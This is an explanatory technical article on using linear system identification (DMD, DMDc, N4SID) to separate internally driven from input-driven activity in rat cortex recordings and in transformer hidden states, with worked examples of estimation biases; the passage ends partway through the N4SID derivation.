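# Separating internally driven from input-driven activity with linear system identification, in brains and language models

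## What it means for activity to be driven from inside or by input

Linear system identification is a family of methods from control engineering that use a record of a system's inputs and outputs to find linear equations describing how the system changes over time. Neuroscientists apply these methods to recordings of many neurons at once, often to find out how much of a brain area's changing activity the area generates itself and how much follows signals from elsewhere. The same question can also be asked of artificial neural networks, including large language models, because their internal activity also changes from one step to the next.

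In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained rats to keep their heads still while loudspeakers on the left and right played clicks at random times. A rat earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. Probes recorded hundreds of neurons in its frontal cortex and in the striatum, a deeper structure to which the frontal cortex projects. Six hundred milliseconds into the sound, the frontal activity might be moving toward the pattern that usually comes before a left turn. A run of left clicks may be pushing it there. Or the rat may have already decided, in which case the activity would keep moving that way even if the clicks stopped. The recorded activity alone could look the same in both cases.

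The random timing of the clicks helps because the response to a click shows how input changes the activity, and the gaps between clicks show how the activity changes without one. Luo and colleagues used both, and concluded that input dominates early in a decision and internal dynamics dominate later. But frontal cortex also receives signals from other brain areas, and no experiment records all of them. "Inside" therefore always means inside the recorded population, given the measured inputs.

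### The linear model

The basic model has two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

Time t advances in equal steps, such as 25-millisecond bins. The state x(t) is a list of numbers that describes the population at step t. With 300 neurons on the probe, researchers would usually compress this description to a few numbers, say eight. The input u(t) is the measured signal that arrives from outside at that step. Here it could be two numbers, the counts of left and right clicks in the bin. The internal operator A is then an eight-by-eight matrix that determines how the present state contributes to the next one, and the input operator B is an eight-by-two matrix that determines how the present clicks contribute. The term w(t) is noise added to the state itself, and it includes everything the other two terms leave out, such as unrecorded brain signals.

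The second equation links this state to the recording. The vector y(t) holds the measured activity of the 300 neurons, C is a 300-by-eight matrix that makes each neuron's activity a weighted sum of the eight state numbers, and v(t) is measurement noise. A disturbance in w(t) becomes part of the state, so A carries it forward into later steps, while an error in v(t) affects only the measurement at time t.

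If A were zero, the state would only reflect the latest input and noise. If B were zero, the clicks would make no difference. Most cases lie in between, and there the word "internal" needs some care. Substituting the state equation into itself gives, leaving out the noise,

x(t) = Aᵗ x(0) + B u(t−1) + A B u(t−2) + A² B u(t−3) + …

A click from three steps ago still affects the present state, but only through A. So activity can come entirely from the clicks and still count as internal once the clicks have passed.

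A system with one state variable shows how large this effect is. Let x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t), with no noise, a start at zero and an input that varies independently from step to step. All of this system's activity comes from its input. Yet the present input predicts only 19% of the variance of the next state, which is the system's input share. The present state predicts the other 81% (0.9 squared), which is the autonomous share, the extra fraction it predicts once the input is known.

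The balance reverses for the change in the state. Subtracting x(t) from both sides gives a change of −0.1 x(t) + u(t), and the input accounts for 95% of its variance. Luo and colleagues analyze the change. They fit a flexible nonlinear function F(z, u) for the rate at which a decision variable z changes, define the autonomous dynamics as F(z, 0) and the input dynamics as F(z, u) − F(z, 0), and compare the two speeds. A system that accumulates clicks and holds the total constant between them has zero autonomous speed, so it is input-dominated on their measure, even though its next state is almost wholly predictable from its present one. Two papers can therefore give the same recording opposite labels and both be correct, if one analyzes the next state and the other analyzes the change.

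Their nonlinear function can also describe two features of a decision that a single linear model cannot. A rat that has made up its mind should stop responding to clicks, but in the linear model a click has the same effect whatever the state. And a stable linear system without input has only one resting point, so it cannot have separate stable end states for "left" and "right". A linear fit can therefore describe at best one stretch of the decision at a time.

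### Where the methods come from

The works discussed here share a state equation, which a survey by Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, gives as the form of a linear dynamical system with external input. They differ in how they fit the equation and what they fit it to. *N4SID* (Van Overschee and De Moor, 1994) introduced two algorithms for systems with both known inputs and noise. They are subspace methods, which recover the hidden state from projections of past and future data. *Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2024) extended subspace identification to take account of neural activity, behaviour and measured input together, and applied it to motor cortex in three monkeys. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) uses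 subspace methods such as N4SID to compare the internal dynamics of two systems separately from their responses to input. Its data include recordings from rats doing the click task.

The comparison between brains and language models comes from *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (Thornhill, 2026), a single-author preprint by Nathan M. Thornhill, an independent researcher. It has not been peer reviewed. Thornhill posted the first version on 17 August 2026 and the second on 8 October 2026. The second version adds several checks and corrects one of the language-model analyses in the first. None of the other works above applies the separation to both cortex and a language model, so this preprint is currently the only source for the comparison.

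### Eigenvalues and time constants

The entries of A are hard to interpret one by one, partly because they depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Using different axes to describe the same eight-dimensional state can change every entry of A, but it doesn't change the system's behaviour or the eigenvalues of A. This is one reason to summarise internal dynamics by the eigenvalues, as Vahidi and colleagues do.

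An eigenvalue belongs to a pattern of activity that A only rescales. If the population is in such a pattern and no input or noise arrives, each step multiplies its strength by the eigenvalue λ, and after n steps the strength is λⁿ times what it was. For λ between 0 and 1 this is exponential decay. With a step of length Δt, the time constant is

τ = −Δt / ln λ

which is the time the pattern takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting strength. For steps of 25 milliseconds:

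| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Left after 250 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 36 ms | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 237 ms | 35% |
| 0.93 | 344 ms | 48% |
| 0.99 | 2,490 ms | 90% |

The middle rows correspond to a result from the rat recordings. Thornhill reports that the dominant eigenvalue (the one with the largest magnitude) rises from about 0.90 before the animal commits to a choice to about 0.93 afterwards. This rise of 0.03 lengthens the time constant by 45%. The same rise from 0.50 to 0.53 would add only about three milliseconds to it.

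Small errors in the eigenvalue likewise become large errors in the time constant. If the true eigenvalue is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.98, the inferred time constant drops by about half. Thornhill found the level of the eigenvalues unreliable in simulations that reduced a network to eight components, and therefore trusts the cortical eigenvalues only for the direction in which they move within a session. So 237 milliseconds is just the eigenvalue 0.90 converted to time, and it would be unwise to treat it as a measured property of rat cortex.

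An eigenvalue also depends on the time step. A pattern that keeps 90% of its strength over 25 milliseconds keeps 81% over 50, so the same decay gives an eigenvalue of 0.90 with 25-millisecond bins and 0.81 with 50-millisecond bins. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which come in pairs and describe a rhythm. The angle sets how far the pattern turns at each step, and the magnitude sets how fast it fades, so the formula for τ uses the magnitude. At a magnitude of exactly 1 the pattern never fades, and above 1 it grows without limit.

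### Loops, prediction and persistence

People who say that a brain area "runs on its own" may mean any of three things. They may mean recurrence, which is when the area's wiring contains loops that can return activity to the neurons it came from. They may mean that the area's past state predicts its next state beyond what the known input predicts. Or they may mean persistence, which is when some internal pattern decays slowly and the dominant eigenvalue is therefore close to 1. These properties are distinct, although a strongly recurrent network often has all three.

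Past activity can predict future activity even in a system without loops. One example is a chain of ten stages, each feeding only the next. A click activates stage one, stage two follows 25 milliseconds later, and so on until the signal drops off the end after 250 milliseconds. The stage active now predicts the next one very well, whether or not another click arrives. The eigenvalues of this chain are all exactly zero, because applying A ten times wipes out any starting state, so they don't show that the chain held on to the click for a quarter of a second. When Thornhill simulated a chain and a recurrent network, the autonomous shares were of similar size. A large autonomous share in cortex therefore doesn't prove that recurrent connections produce it, as the preprint acknowledges.

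A single unit that feeds back onto itself with a strength of 0.1 has a loop, but the loop has almost no effect. Activity falls to a tenth within one step, a time constant of 11 milliseconds. If the input varies independently from step to step, the past state predicts just 1% of the next state's variance. Cortex has many loops, and whether they matter for the activity in a given task depends on how strong they are.

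Activity can also contain a persistent pattern even when its own past predicts little of it. For example, 98% of a population's variance might copy the latest input, while the other 2% belongs to a slow pattern, independent of that input, with an eigenvalue of 0.95. That is the dominant eigenvalue, and it gives a time constant of nearly half a second, but the autonomous share is below 2%. The dominant eigenvalue describes the slowest pattern, however little of the activity that pattern accounts for.

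Whether a model attributes activity to internal dynamics or to input depends on which inputs are known. Vahidi and colleagues give the example of a subject whose hand follows a target on a screen. If the target moves up and down once a second, activity in motor cortex will also repeat once a second, and if the target slows, the neural rhythm will slow too. A model that is not given the target's position will attribute this rhythm to A. In their simulation, the methods that ignored the input made this error, and their estimated eigenvalues shifted toward those of the input. Giving the model the target's position removes this particular error, but a rhythmic signal from an unrecorded brain area could still be mistaken for internal dynamics.

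### The hidden states of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, two of the five models that Thornhill analysed). Each layer produces a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A forward pass over 12 tokens in a 28-layer model produces 336 hidden states, one for each token position at each layer.

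To compute the hidden state at layer 10 and position 6, for example, the model uses the hidden states of layer 9 at position 6 and, through a mechanism called attention, at positions 1 to 5. It uses nothing from layer 10 or above and nothing from later positions. Every connection in the grid leads one layer up, so a forward pass has no loop across its depth. The layers therefore form a feedforward chain, like the ten stages.

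This leaves no obvious candidate for "time" in the linear model. One can let t count layers at a fixed position, which means analysing a chain, or let t count positions in the text at a fixed layer, as Thornhill does for the main comparison with the brain. The second option looks more like a recording over time, but the hidden state at layer 10, position 5 does not feed into the one at layer 10, position 6. The two states are similar because both draw, through attention, on much of the same earlier text. An operator A fitted along the positions may therefore predict well, but it does not describe a signal passing from one state to the next. Thornhill treats this mixing by attention as a limitation of the analogy, not as evidence of recurrence over time.

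When the model writes, it is in a closed loop, because each token it receives after the prompt depends on its own earlier states. At the end of a forward pass, the model has a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs another pass. Later passes can also use the hidden states of earlier positions, but these follow from the text, so only the text needs to be kept between passes. The rat's clicks, by contrast, are an exogenous input, because their timing did not depend on activity in its frontal cortex.

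## Choosing the state, the input and the time step

Before fitting A and B, a researcher has to decide which activity to treat as the state, which signal to treat as the input and how long each time step is. Different choices can give different results from the same recording.

The choice of which neurons to include in the state determines which signals count as internal. In *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, Thornhill pools all the frontal and striatal neurons from a session of the click task into one population, so signals between the two areas are part of the internal dynamics. If the state contained only the frontal neurons, signals from the striatum would be external. If the model didn't include them as inputs, some of their effect would appear in the noise and some in A.

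### Building the input from the task

For the click task, Huang and colleagues use the numbers of left and right clicks in each 50-millisecond bin as the input. Thornhill analyses the same recordings but uses the running difference between the left and right counts and its change within each bin. These similar-looking choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a population accumulates clicks perfectly, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + d(t), where d(t) is the difference between left and right clicks in bin t. With d(t) as the input, the fit gives A = 1 and B = 1, and the past state predicts most of the next one. The input could instead be the running difference D(t), the sum of d up to and including bin t. If the state started at zero, x(t+1) then equals D(t) exactly, so the input predicts everything and the autonomous share is zero. The population hasn't changed, but the researcher has done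 the accumulating before the fit. Real frontal activity is not a perfect accumulator, so the effect in the rats would be smaller, but it would still be unwise to compare autonomous shares computed with these two kinds of input.

Some tasks have no stream of stimuli to count. For recordings from rat orbitofrontal cortex, an area that helps value options, Thornhill's input is a response curve of fixed shape that starts at a task event, plus the same curve multiplied by the value of the offered reward. For monkeys that navigate mentally between landmarks, the curve starts when a movement begins, and the second copy is multiplied by the number of steps. The analyst chooses the curve's shape, so if the actual response to the event has a different shape, it can look like internal dynamics. The monkey's brain also helps determine when a movement starts, so this input isn't exogenous in the way a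 click is.

Inputs of this kind have the advantage that they cannot be artifacts of the fit, because they come from the task and not from the neural data.

### Inferring the input from the activity

Researchers can also estimate the input with a latent-variable model, which explains a recording through unmeasured quantities. Huang and colleagues mention this as a possible step before their own analysis. The approach is attractive for areas that get most of their input from unrecorded brain areas.

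When the input is inferred from the recording, the same data have to determine both the input and the internal dynamics. For any recording, setting A to zero and defining u(t) as the next state gives a perfect fit in which the population looks entirely input-driven. A latent-variable model has to rule this out by restricting the input, for example by requiring it to be smooth or to consist of rare events, and the resulting split between internal and input-driven activity depends on the restriction. Thornhill cites work on prefrontal cortex by Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) as an example of the same difficulty. Without recordings from the areas that supply the input, linear models driven by recurrence and linear models driven by input can describe the data about equally well.

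### Imposing the input

An experimenter who imposes the input knows exactly what it was and can make it independent of the brain's state. *Accurate EEG-based linear state-space model of cortical dynamics* (Bakels, van de Ruit and Jafarian, 2025) analysed an earlier experiment in which a robotic handle moved people's relaxed wrists while 62 electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The movement was a sum of sine waves between 0.8 and 19.2 Hz that repeated every 1.25 seconds. Such an input is "persistently exciting", meaning it contains enough different frequencies to set off every pattern the model is supposed to find.

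The researchers averaged up to 160 repetitions into a single response for each of seven participants. They fitted models with a 15-number state to six participants, tested them on the seventh, and repeated this with each participant held out in turn. PO-MOESP, a subspace method closely related to N4SID, accounted for 86.7% of the variance in the held-out responses, compared with 81.6% for N4SID.

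So a linear model can describe the brain's response to a known movement fairly well. But these percentages don't estimate how much activity the movement caused, because averaging removes most activity that isn't locked to the movement, including whatever the brain was doing on its own. Everyone also received the same waveform, so the test on a held-out person shows that people respond alike, but doesn't show that the model could predict the response to a new movement. The estimator Bakels and colleagues define also uses the measured EEG to correct itself at every half-millisecond step. At that step length, repeating the last sample would account for over 99% of the variance of a 19.2 Hz sine wave.

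A signal imposed on the wrist travels through the spinal cord and the thalamus before it reaches the cortex, and any delay or filtering on the way can become part of the fitted state.

Which input should an experimenter impose? Ogino, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience*, start from a formula for the error in the estimated A. If B is known, every state variable is observed and the recording is long, the expected squared error is approximately

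E‖Â − A‖² ≈ (1/T) · tr(Σ_ξ) · (1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + … + 1/μₙ)

where T is the number of steps, tr(Σ_ξ) is the total variance of the noise that enters the state at each step, and the μ's are the variances of the state along its principal axes. Because the formula adds up reciprocals, the direction with the least variance matters most. If a state has variances of 1, 1 and 0.01, the sum is 102. Doubling the first variance lowers it only to 101.5, whereas raising the last one to 0.1 lowers it to 12. The best input therefore excites the patterns that are otherwise faint.

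One of their simulated networks had a lasting 10 Hz rhythm and a damped 40 Hz rhythm. Without stimulation, the 40 Hz rhythm soon died out, and the estimate of A was wrong in the part that produced this rhythm. A single pulse revived the rhythm and improved the estimate. Sine waves work best at the network's own frequencies, because each cycle then adds to the last. At those frequencies, a pattern whose eigenvalue has magnitude r grows to 1/(1 − r) times the push it receives per step, which is 20 times for r = 0.95. For a network with rhythms at 10 and 20 Hz, an input with both frequencies gave better estimates than one with a flat spectrum and the same total energy. In a seven-node network, the error was smallest when the pulse went to a hub that sent signals to all the other nodes.

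Nobody knows these frequencies before the experiment, so Ogino and colleagues propose working in rounds. The experimenter records spontaneous activity, estimates A, uses the estimate to choose the frequencies and the site, stimulates, and estimates A again. In a simulated 32-channel network, the error came close to the theoretical optimum after two designs.

They also tested whether estimates of A from 20 time steps could distinguish five simulated brain states. Accuracy was 78.2% with designed pulses and 24.2% without stimulation, compared with about 20% for guessing. Recordings without stimulation had to be ten times as long to reach comparable accuracy. But they picked the best stimulation site separately for each brain state, which an experimenter couldn't do without already knowing the state.

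All of these results come from simulations. The main ones also assume that B is known and that the whole state is observed, and neither is true of a probe in frontal cortex. Separating internal dynamics from input requires estimating B as well, which the paper covers in an appendix. Safety limits on stimulation strength narrow the choice of input further.

### What happens with a substitute input

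In most recordings, the available input is only a proxy for the signal that reaches the neurons. Huang and colleagues tested how much this affects InputDSA. This method fits A and B to each dataset, rotates one system's coordinates to match the other's as closely as possible, and then measures the remaining difference between their operators.

They combined two internal operators with two input operators to make four simulated systems, and generated four datasets from each. Every system had 20 state variables, of which the method could observe two. Before the fit, they corrupted the input in one of ten ways:

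- adding white noise, pink noise (which is stronger at low frequencies), uniform noise, random impulses or a slow drift
- multiplying the input by random factors, or rotating its axes
- low-pass filtering it, smoothing it over time, or replacing random parts of it with zeros

To put these on one scale, they computed a signal-to-error ratio,

SER = Var(u) / Var(ũ − u)

where u is the true input and ũ the corrupted one. At a ratio of 1, the error varies as much as the signal. They then correlated the distances between datasets obtained with the true input and those obtained with the corrupted input. The correlations mostly stayed above 0.75 until the ratio came close to 1, and declined slowly after that. Passing the input through 700 random fourth-order polynomials gave a similar picture. Distances between internal operators were the most robust and distances between input operators the least.

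The ratio roughly measures how bad a substitute is. Replacing the input with zeros gives a ratio of exactly 1, because the error is as large as the signal. Shrinking the input to 5% of its size gives 1.1, even though this loses no information, because making B 20 times larger compensates for it.

The more realistic test used a recurrent network that controlled a simulated arm with four muscles and learned to reach for random targets. Its true input was a list of 12 numbers describing the arm, the visual scene and the network's own last action. Huang and colleagues compared versions of the network from 20 points in training, first using the true input and then substitutes such as the network's actions, the arm's position or velocity, and the task instruction. For the input operators, substitutes that resembled the true input more closely generally gave more accurate distances. Actions resembled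 it most, as might be expected since it included the last action. For the internal operators, every substitute, even random numbers, gave distances that correlated strongly with the correct ones.

This last result is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know which networks have similar internal dynamics, but it doesn't show that the method separated those dynamics from the input. Random numbers contain no information about the network, so with enough data the fit gives them a B close to zero, and A is roughly what it would be without an input term. The ranking was therefore correct even when the fit had removed none of the input's effect. Perhaps the input had little effect on A, or distorted it in a similar way throughout training.

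A fit can rank networks correctly even if it gets every eigenvalue wrong. Suppose three networks have true dominant eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a fit estimates them as 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The estimated distances between the networks are exactly half the true ones, so they correlate perfectly. But with 25-millisecond steps, the first network's true time constant is 36 milliseconds and its estimated one is 112.

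Huang and colleagues found errors in this direction themselves. As they added more noise to the input, both in the simulated systems and in the reaching network, B shrank toward zero and the eigenvalues of A rose. For one state variable and one input, they derive the estimates that least squares would give:

â = a + b · σ_xu σ_ee / [σ_xx (σ_uu + σ_ee) − σ_xu²]

b̂ = b · (σ_xx σ_uu − σ_xu²) / [σ_xx (σ_uu + σ_ee) − σ_xu²]

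Here a and b are the true values, σ_xx, σ_uu and σ_ee are the variances of the state, the input and the noise added to the input, and σ_xu is the covariance between state and input. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, the state and the input each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. With a signal-to-error ratio of 1, the estimate of a rises to 0.64 and the estimate of b falls to 0.21.

The error in *a* disappears if the state and the input are uncorrelated. This favours click counts as an input, because the clicks come at random times and the count in one bin has little to do with the state before it. A running difference changes slowly, so a state that responds to clicks will correlate with it, and any mismatch between the running difference and the real input can then distort *A*.

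### Bins, smoothing and principal components

Short bins preserve fast changes but contain few spikes. A neuron that fires ten times a second produces on average one spike in every four 25-millisecond bins, so its count in each bin is mostly noise. In a simple regression, noise in the measured state makes activity look less persistent than it is. Longer bins average out some of the noise but hide patterns that fade within a bin. The time step affects both the eigenvalues and the autonomous share.

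Smoothing has the opposite effect, and it can be large. For the rat recordings, Huang and colleagues smooth the spike counts in their 50-millisecond bins with a Gaussian kernel that has a standard deviation of 250 milliseconds and is causal, meaning it averages only over the present and the past. Applying half a Gaussian of this width to pure noise gives neighbouring bins a correlation of about 0.89. Regressing each bin on the one before then gives an eigenvalue of 0.89 and a time constant of about 430 milliseconds, even though the data have no dynamics. Smoothing also spreads the response to a click over several later bins. If the click counts are not smoothed too, the fit can only explain this spread through A.

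The smoothing is the same before and after commitment, so it would not by itself produce a difference between the two periods. But it makes the absolute persistence hard to interpret and carries some activity from before commitment into the period after.

Principal component analysis replaces hundreds of neurons with the few combinations that vary most, but these need not be the ones that determine how the state develops. In the 10 and 40 Hz example of Ogino and colleagues, the damped rhythm contributed almost nothing to the leading components of the unstimulated recording, so keeping only those components would have lost it. Losing a fast pattern makes the remaining activity look more persistent on average, while losing a slow but faint one can lower the dominant eigenvalue. The dropped components may also continue to influence those that remain, which can appear in the fit as memory within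 the reduced state. This is another reason to be cautious about the eigenvalues that Thornhill estimates from eight components.

Huang and colleagues keep enough components to explain 99% of the variance, then reduce them to three dimensions with Isomap, a nonlinear method designed to preserve distances along the curved surface on which the data lie. The eigenvalues therefore describe movement in the Isomap coordinates. Huang and colleagues do not test how Isomap or the smoothing affects persistence.

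The state has no single correct size either. Bakels and colleagues found plausible sizes of 3, 7, 10, 15, 17 and 18. For one participant, the variance accounted for rose from 72% at size 3 to 90% at size 15, but only to 92% at size 18, so they chose 15. Huang and colleagues recommend comparing the model's predictions on held-out data with a simple baseline that copies the present value into the next step. This comparison is useful for smoothed data, where copying already predicts well.

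### What counts as time in a language model

In a language model, t can count layers, token positions or generated tokens. Thornhill analyses all three.

| What t counts | Input | Can the state affect later input? |
|---|---|---|
| Token positions at one layer | Embeddings of the text | No, if the text is fixed in advance |
| Layers at one token | Information that attention brings from other positions | Yes, by influencing what attention brings in |
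| Generated tokens | Tokens the model has just produced | Yes, through the text |

When the time steps are token positions, Thornhill uses the hidden states at the last 12 positions of each text as the state, taken at six depths between 40% and 90% of the way through the layers. The input is the first eight principal components of the embeddings at the same positions. This records the input better than any brain recording does, because it comes from the text the model received. But the result depends on the number of components, and the two models that Thornhill re-examined changed from input-dominated to autonomous-dominated when two were used instead of eight.

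The inputs should also be aligned with the states they affect. Token 7 enters the stack at position 7 and directly affects the hidden states there, but the linear model predicts state 7 from state 6 and input 6. If input 6 is the embedding of token 6, the fit lacks the token with the most direct effect on state 7 and may underestimate the input share. Shifting the embeddings by one position, so that input 6 is the embedding of token 7, would fix this.

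Thornhill treats layers as time steps and includes no input. The state is the hidden state at a single position, so the information that attention brings in from other positions at every layer is an unmeasured input. No input would be needed if the state covered every position in the text. This input isn't exogenous either, because the hidden state at a position helps determine how much attention takes from each of the others. Each layer also has its own weights, so one A for several layers can only be a kind of average. Thornhill fits A in windows of four layers, after rescaling every hidden state to the same length. Without the rescaling, hidden states that grew by 5% per layer and otherwise stayed the same would give an eigenvalue of 1.05.

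Generated tokens are the only option with a true loop, because each new token passes through the whole stack again and carries a signal back to the layers it came from. The input is not exogenous here either.

The calculation inside the model is nearly the same as the one for token positions. Apart from rounding, a transformer computes the same hidden states for a given text whether it wrote the text or received it. An experimenter can therefore break the loop from the model's output back to its input by giving it a text written in advance. There is no equivalent way to impose the input on a brain.

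## Estimating the internal dynamics by regression and by subspace identification

Once researchers have chosen the state, the input and the time step, the simplest way to estimate A and B is to regress each state on the one before it. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) does this for systems without an input. It places states 1 to m−1 side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and states 2 to m as the columns of a matrix X′, so that each column of X′ comes one step after the same column of X. The least-squares estimate is then

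A = X′ X⁺

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which does the job of an inverse for matrices that don't have one.

Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, extended the method to systems with an input, which engineers call a control. One of their motivating examples is an infectious disease. The state is the number of infections in each place, and the input is the number of vaccinations. Their method, DMDc, collects the inputs in a matrix U, stacks it under X, and estimates both operators in a single regression:

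[A B] = X′ [X; U]⁺

With 300 neurons, A alone would have 90,000 entries, so DMDc also reduces the number of variables. It uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into patterns and gives each a singular value that measures its strength. Keeping only the strongest patterns works much like principal component analysis. DMDc decomposes the stacked matrix [X; U] to compute the pseudoinverse, and decomposes X′ to get the coordinates of the reduced state. Using the stacked matrix for both would mix the inputs into the state.

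In a simulation with five state variables, two random inputs and 100 measured variables, DMDc recovered a model whose frequency response was indistinguishable from that of the true system. But those 100 variables contained all the information about the state, and the regression was given the exact inputs. In a brain recording, some inputs may be unmeasured, the measurements are noisy, and most neurons are not recorded, and each of these problems distorts the regression differently.

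### A missing input

Take a system with one state variable, x(t+1) = 0.6 x(t) + u(t), and no noise. The input changes slowly: each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new random number. Fitting DMD to x alone gives

â = (0.6 + 0.9) / (1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 1.5 / 1.54 = 0.974

With 25-millisecond steps, the true time constant is 49 milliseconds and the estimated one is 950 milliseconds. The estimated decay factor per step is also higher than the input's 0.9, so the system looks more persistent than both its true dynamics and its input.

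This happens because the present state and the present input both reflect earlier inputs and are therefore correlated. Without u in the regression, x gets the credit for part of what u does:

â = a + b · Cov(x, u) / Var(x)

Here the second term is 0.374. The wrong model still explains 95% of the variance of the next state, so the quality of the fit does not reveal the error. DMDc recovers a = 0.6 and b = 1 exactly when it is given the input.

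The formula also shows that omitting an input does not bias A if the input is uncorrelated with the present state. Huang and colleagues derive the matrix version of this relation between DMD and DMDc. Random clicks come close to meeting the condition, so leaving them out should bias A only a little. Slow signals from other brain areas are more likely to bias A, and researchers usually don't have those inputs.

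### Noise in the measurements

Now let x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t), with an input that varies independently from step to step. The researcher knows the input but measures the state with noise, y(t) = x(t) + v(t), and the noise makes up 20% of the variance of y. Regressing y(t+1) on y(t) and u(t) gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 instead of 0.9, and the estimated time constant falls from 237 milliseconds to 76. The noise increases the variance of y(t) but doesn't help predict y(t+1), so the estimate remains biased however long the recording is.

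A missing slow input raises the estimated eigenvalue and measurement noise lowers it, so the two errors can cancel. In the system whose true eigenvalue is 0.6, noise amounting to 38% of the measured variance would lower the estimate from 0.974 to 0.6. A plausible eigenvalue is therefore weak evidence that the fit is sound.

One way to remove the noise's effect on the estimate is to also predict two steps ahead. In the system with the true value of 0.9, y(t) predicts y(t+1) with a coefficient of 0.72 and y(t+2) with a coefficient of 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648. The noise shrinks both coefficients by the same factor, so their ratio, 0.648/0.72, is the correct 0.9. Subspace identification applies the same idea to many variables and many time steps.

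### Neurons outside the recording

Proctor and colleagues intend DMDc for systems with far more measurements than active patterns. They contrast it with classical system identification, which engineers developed for systems with more state variables than sensors. A probe that records 300 neurons misses many others in the surrounding brain area, and these can carry information that the recorded ones lack, so DMDc may not suit such a recording even though it has many measurements.

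Suppose a researcher records x_o but not x_h, and that

x_o(t+1) = 0.5 x_o(t) + 0.5 x_h(t)

x_h(t+1) = 0.8 x_h(t) + u(t)

The input reaches only the unrecorded neuron. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x_o(t+1) = 0.5 x_o(t) + 0.5 u(t−1) + 0.4 u(t−2) + 0.32 u(t−3) + …

Past inputs get weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.32 and so on, although no input reaches x_o directly. The weights fall by a factor of 0.8 per step because activity in the unrecorded neuron decays at that rate. If a researcher interprets these weights as the input operator B, the estimate of B will include internal dynamics.

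Huang and colleagues give the general formula. With o for recorded neurons and h for hidden ones, it is

x_o(t+1) = A_oo x_o(t) + B_o u(t) + Σᵢ A_oh A_hhⁱ⁻¹ [A_ho x_o(t−i) + B_h u(t−i)]

where the sum runs over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A_oh is the part of A that carries hidden activity into recorded neurons, A_ho carries recorded activity into hidden ones, and A_hh describes the hidden neurons' effect on each other. Every weight on a past input contains A_oh, and from the second term on it also contains powers of A_hh. The sum has no end, but in practice one can stop once the powers of A_hh have become small. With a decay of 0.8 per step, that takes 21 steps if "small" means 1% of the first weight.

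A DMDc fit without past bins makes a different error. If the input in the two-neuron example is independent from step to step, regressing x_o(t+1) on x_o(t) and u(t) gives B = 0 and A = 0.93. The fit therefore attributes everything to internal dynamics, with a time constant of about 340 milliseconds, although the system's slowest pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.8 and a time constant of 112 milliseconds.

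Adding past bins to the regression, which researchers call a delay embedding, repairs this only partly. The equation

x_o(t+1) = 1.3 x_o(t) − 0.4 x_o(t−1) + 0.5 u(t−1)

is also exact for the same system, and the coefficients 1.3 and −0.4 correspond to the correct eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.8. But this equation has one weight on past inputs where the earlier one has infinitely many. Once the regression includes several past bins of both state and input, many such equations fit equally well, and the data can't decide which weights belong to B.

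### How N4SID works

The regressions above treat the recorded activity as the state. Subspace identification treats the state as unknown and estimates it from the part of the past that helps predict the future. Van Overschee and De Moor (1996) explain in *Subspace Identification for Linear Systems* that older methods first estimated the matrices, usually by an iterative search that could fail to converge, and then used them to compute the states. Subspace methods estimate the states first and then the matrices, by ordinary regression.

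N4SID starts by cutting the recording into short windows. Suppose the recording has eight measured components, two inputs and 1,000 bins, and the researcher chooses windows of five bins. For each time t, N4SID builds three columns. The first contains the activity and inputs from the five bins before t, the second contains the activity from the five bins starting at t, and the third contains the inputs from those same five bins. Moving t forward one bin at a time produces three matrices with 991 columns each. W_p holds the past activity and inputs in 50 rows, Y_f holds the future activity in 40 rows, and U_f holds the future inputs in 10 rows. Matrices like these, in which each measurement reappears higher up in the next column, are called block Hankel matrices.

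If there is no noise, repeated use of the state equation gives

Y_f = Γ X_f + H U_f

Each column of X_f is the state at that column's time t. Γ stacks C, CA, CA² and so on vertically, and describes how the state at time t affects the outputs over the following bins. H describes the effect of inputs that arrive after t. The researcher knows Y_f and U_f and wants to estimate Γ and X_f.

The next step removes H U_f, the activity that future inputs cause. N4SID regresses Y_f on the past W_p and the future inputs U_f together and then keeps only the part that belongs to the past:

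O = L W_p

where L contains the regression coefficients on the past. Both sets of predictors have to be in the regression at once. If the input is slow, the state at time t is correlated with the inputs that follow, so subtracting everything that U_f alone can predict would remove some of the state as well.

Engineers call O an oblique projection. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) shows that it equals the best least-squares prediction of future activity from past data, and describes this as the main step of N4SID. Huang and colleagues' pseudocode omits the final multiplication by W_p. An implementation needs this step because L alone has no columns for time and can't yield a state at each step.

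Predicting from the past also removes noise. Measurement noise and new disturbances to the state after t can't be predicted from anything before t, so in a long recording neither contributes to O. Disturbances from before t remain, as they should, because by time t they are part of the state. This leaves O ≈ Γ X_f.

A singular value decomposition then separates the two factors. It writes O as U₁S₁V₁ᵀ, and the estimates are

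Γ = U₁ S₁^½ and X_f = S₁^½ V₁ᵀ

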